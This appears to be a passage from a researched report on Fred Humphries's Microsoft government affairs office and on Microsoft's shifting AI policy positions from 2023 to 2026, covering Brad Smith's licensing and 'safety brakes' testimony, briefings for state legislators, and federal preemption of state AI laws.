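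Meridian's profile lists AI first. The rest is nearly the same as Temple's list, in the same order, with racial equity added and taxes removed, so someone at Microsoft probably took the old text and put AI at the top. "Emerging technologies" is still at the end.

The change is hard to date from the profiles. Meridian's text was in use by January 2026. It must have been written after June 2021, because it includes the UN team in Humphries's job, and that team was still separate in June 2021.

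Scoop News Group's *Federal Innovation Series* (2023), the web page for a conference on AI in government, lists Danyelle Solomon as "Director, AI Public Policy" in Microsoft's US Government Affairs. Humphries's office therefore had an AI policy specialist by November 1, 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, though Microsoft may have created the post earlier.

Humphries seems to have come to AI as the subjects of his government affairs work changed, rather than through technical or safety work. If he had a background in either, his profiles would probably mention a research project or a seat on a related body, though short profiles leave out a great deal. Meridian lists 11 boards and councils for him, including those of a hospital, a law school and an organization that supports elections abroad, but none devoted to AI. Microsoft's responsible AI staff also worked in a different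 branch of Smith's department.

### What Humphries himself has said

Humphries mentioned AI once in his interview with National Journal, while talking about Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's Covid-19 vaccine program, so the interview probably took place in the second half of 2020. Asked about Microsoft's other big policy issues, he began with the pandemic and said technology companies were trying to coordinate with the administration. He said the work involved technology and cloud computing, and that "there's an AI aspect as well." He then moved on to cybersecurity, misinformation and the need for technology companies to earn trust. He described AI as something Microsoft could offer the government and did not discuss how the government should regulate it.

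He came closer to that question in June 2021, in *Stronger Together*, a post written with Casper Klynge, then his counterpart for Europe. President Biden was meeting European Union leaders that week, and Humphries and Klynge called for a technology alliance between the United States and the EU. They proposed cooperation in five areas, including AI under the second, norms for responsible technology. They wrote that much more had to be done to build trust in AI and in the use of open data. They also welcomed "positive signals" from the Biden administration about the European Commission's proposed AI law, which later became the EU's AI Act. They thought it could become a foundation for cooperation between regulators.

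The post is mainly an argument about diplomacy and trade, and does not go into what an AI law should require. Humphries and Klynge wanted the two governments to coordinate their technology rules, even if the rules did not fully converge, and to give companies and civil society a formal way to advise the new US-EU Trade and Technology Council. Microsoft would benefit from coordination because it sells the same products on both sides of the Atlantic. Because the post has two authors, readers cannot tell which of them wrote the passage on AI, or whether their staff did.

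Humphries spoke at the November 2023 conference in Pentagon City, Virginia, too. He lobbies the government about AI rules, and he shared the opening session with Candice Ling, senior vice president of Microsoft Federal, which sells AI and other technology to the US government. FedScoop's agenda lists their 15-minute session as "Co-Innovating with Government" but doesn't summarize their remarks. Scoop News Group offered the event on demand, so a recording may exist. Later that morning, Solomon moderated a panel on ground rules for safe and trusted AI, with a General Services Administration official and Duke Health's chief data scientist. Most of the other sessions were about using AI in federal agencies.

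None of the eight posts on Humphries's Microsoft author page has AI in its title. His known statements do not cover licensing, catastrophic risks or whether federal law should override state law. He may well have discussed all of these with officials, because much of a lobbyist's work is private conversation. The positions below are Smith's, and Humphries's staff would normally have had to present them to lawmakers whether or not he agreed with them.

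### What Smith asked for in 2023, 2025 and 2026

In September 2023 Smith testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on a framework for AI legislation by the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley. Blumenthal had held out against Microsoft's antitrust settlement as a state attorney general, but Smith praised the plan, including its proposal for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. "Microsoft supports this approach," he wrote, though he noted that many important details remained open.

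His most concrete proposal was for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical systems such as the power grid. Regulators would define which systems were risky enough to need them. Developers would have to include a way to detect unintended behavior and shut the system down. Companies using the system would have to test regularly that they could keep it under human control. Such systems could run only in licensed data centers, which would give people another place to intervene.

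Smith also suggested that cloud companies should know who was using highly capable models in sensitive cases, much as banks must know their customers. As a major cloud provider, Microsoft would have had to comply with these rules. But it could have afforded to comply, while smaller competitors might not have, so licensing was not necessarily against its interests.

Republicans controlled the Senate by May 2025, when the Commerce Committee held a hearing on winning an AI race with China. In *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked for faster federal permits for data centers and the power grid, more money for basic research, and access to government data for training AI. He estimated the country would need half a million new electricians over the next decade. He also wanted the administration to drop numerical limits on chip exports to countries such as Poland and India but keep security standards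 for the data centers receiving them. He did not repeat his request for licensing in the written testimony.

Smith went further in his answers to senators. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "disastrous." Smith agreed and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels," according to the hearing transcript (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

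This is hard to reconcile with his support for licensing in 2023, since a license is a form of advance approval. But Smith still supported some regulation. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described the four executives at the hearing as pressing for minimal regulation, but Smith and Altman disagreed on whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards. Altman said he didn't think it was necessary, and Smith said yes. Smith also supported labels for AI-generated images and audio, as he had in 2023.

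In July 2026 Brad Smith complained about the lack of clear rules. The Commerce Department had just used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two advanced models, and officials had pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of another. Smith told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, that this amounted to "regulation without transparent or complete rules," which left businesses unable to plan. He thought the government had been right to act on a real security concern but had only export controls to do it with. He said frontier models do need assessment before release, and he wanted light-touch regulation with enough authority to do what was necessary.

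That is closer to his 2023 position than to what he told Cruz, although an assessment before release does not necessarily involve a license. His requests seem to have changed with what the people in power were willing to consider. Humphries's team probably had to return to some of the same congressional offices with a different message.

### Teaching state legislators about AI

The office also briefed state officials. Ryan Harkins, a senior director of public policy in US Government Affairs, prepared a presentation, *The AI Moment*, that the National Conference of State Legislatures keeps on its website. The presentation is undated, but its comparison of data storage costs ends in 2023, so he probably gave the talk that year.

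Much of the presentation is a beginner's lesson. Harkins explained a language model by asking his audience which word should follow "a beautiful blue," with "sky," "bird," "butterfly" and "flower" as candidates. He then cited GPT-4's bar exam score to show how powerful such a model can be. The next slides covered possible uses of AI in medicine, farming and education, and then the history of Microsoft's responsible AI program. A legislator who knew little about AI would have learned the basics from a company with a large stake in the rules, which is one way lobbyists gain influence before anyone has written a bill.

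The policy part starts with five points, including safety brakes for critical infrastructure and more transparency. These appear to be the five-point blueprint from *Governing AI*, which Smith presented at a Microsoft event in Washington, DC. In this case, Harkins's office was passing on a position Smith had already announced.

Harkins then suggested that states pass comprehensive privacy laws, set up task forces to look for gaps in existing law, and write rules for their own use of AI. He also suggested legislation on political deepfakes, and laws requiring risk assessments and covering automated systems that make consequential decisions about people. The last idea is substantial because such a law could apply to many private companies.

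Other staff followed particular legislatures. Microsoft's list of blog posts on AI includes an April 2024 post by Colleen Kerr, a lawyer in state government affairs, on that year's legislative session in Washington state.

### Federal preemption

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from enforcing their own AI rules, whether or not it replaces them with federal ones.

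In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. A Senate version in June instead made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funds, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025). A state could in principle have kept its AI laws by giving up the funds. The moratorium failed. In November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the idea.

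President Trump also tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order, but it depended on several agencies to carry it out. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" laws and declare states that had them ineligible for broadband money. By June 2026 it had not published its evaluation, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that evaluation before considering a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued the policy statement the order required.

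Meanwhile, states kept legislating. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, noted in January that New York and California had passed similar laws on transparency and catastrophic risk for the most advanced models. Lawmakers in Washington state, where Microsoft is based, were working on other AI bills.

The two main proposals in Congress in 2026 would combine preemption of state AI laws with new federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft in June. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For three years,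 states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models." Laws on how people use AI, such as a ban on political deepfakes, would probably survive. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

In September, senators were negotiating a tougher bill, which was still a draft in the middle of the month. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027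 will have to be reintroduced.

Smith told Cruz at a May 2025 hearing that federal rules should preempt state ones and stressed the need for federal leadership, particularly on product safety, according to Tiber Creek Group's summary, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026) names Microsoft as a member of the Alliance, which wants federal law to preempt state law only on the specific AI issues for which Congress creates a national approach. Under that principle, a federal law on catastrophic risk would displace California's rules on the same subject but not its privacy law. Microsoft does not necessarily agree with every position the group takes.

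Humphries's office is central to this dispute because it works on both federal and state policy, and he has run both teams. Suppose a state legislature is about to pass an AI bill that Microsoft finds costly but could improve with amendments. If Congress is likely to override the state law within months, the company has less reason to make concessions. If Congress is stuck, as it was throughout 2025, the state bill may be the only law on the subject for years, so Microsoft needs to negotiate seriously. The federal staff have the best information about Congress, and the state staff know which amendments are possible.

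The same arrangement makes the office's work with state legislators awkward, because they usually dislike losing their powers to Washington. Some of those who heard Harkins suggest laws on risk assessments may later have learned that Microsoft's president wanted federal rules to replace state ones. The two positions are compatible, since a company can prefer one national law and still help states write reasonable laws until Congress passes it. But the office has to explain this to legislators whose votes it will need again on taxes, privacy and data centers.

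Preemption in the Senate draft would free Microsoft from differing state AI laws, but the draft would also let the federal government block a model, which is close to the advance approval that Smith opposed in 2025. Whether Microsoft would be better off depends on how strict the state laws would otherwise become, and Humphries's staff are well placed to judge that. According to Meridian, Humphries sets Microsoft's strategy for engaging governments on AI, which probably includes advising on whether to accept such terms.
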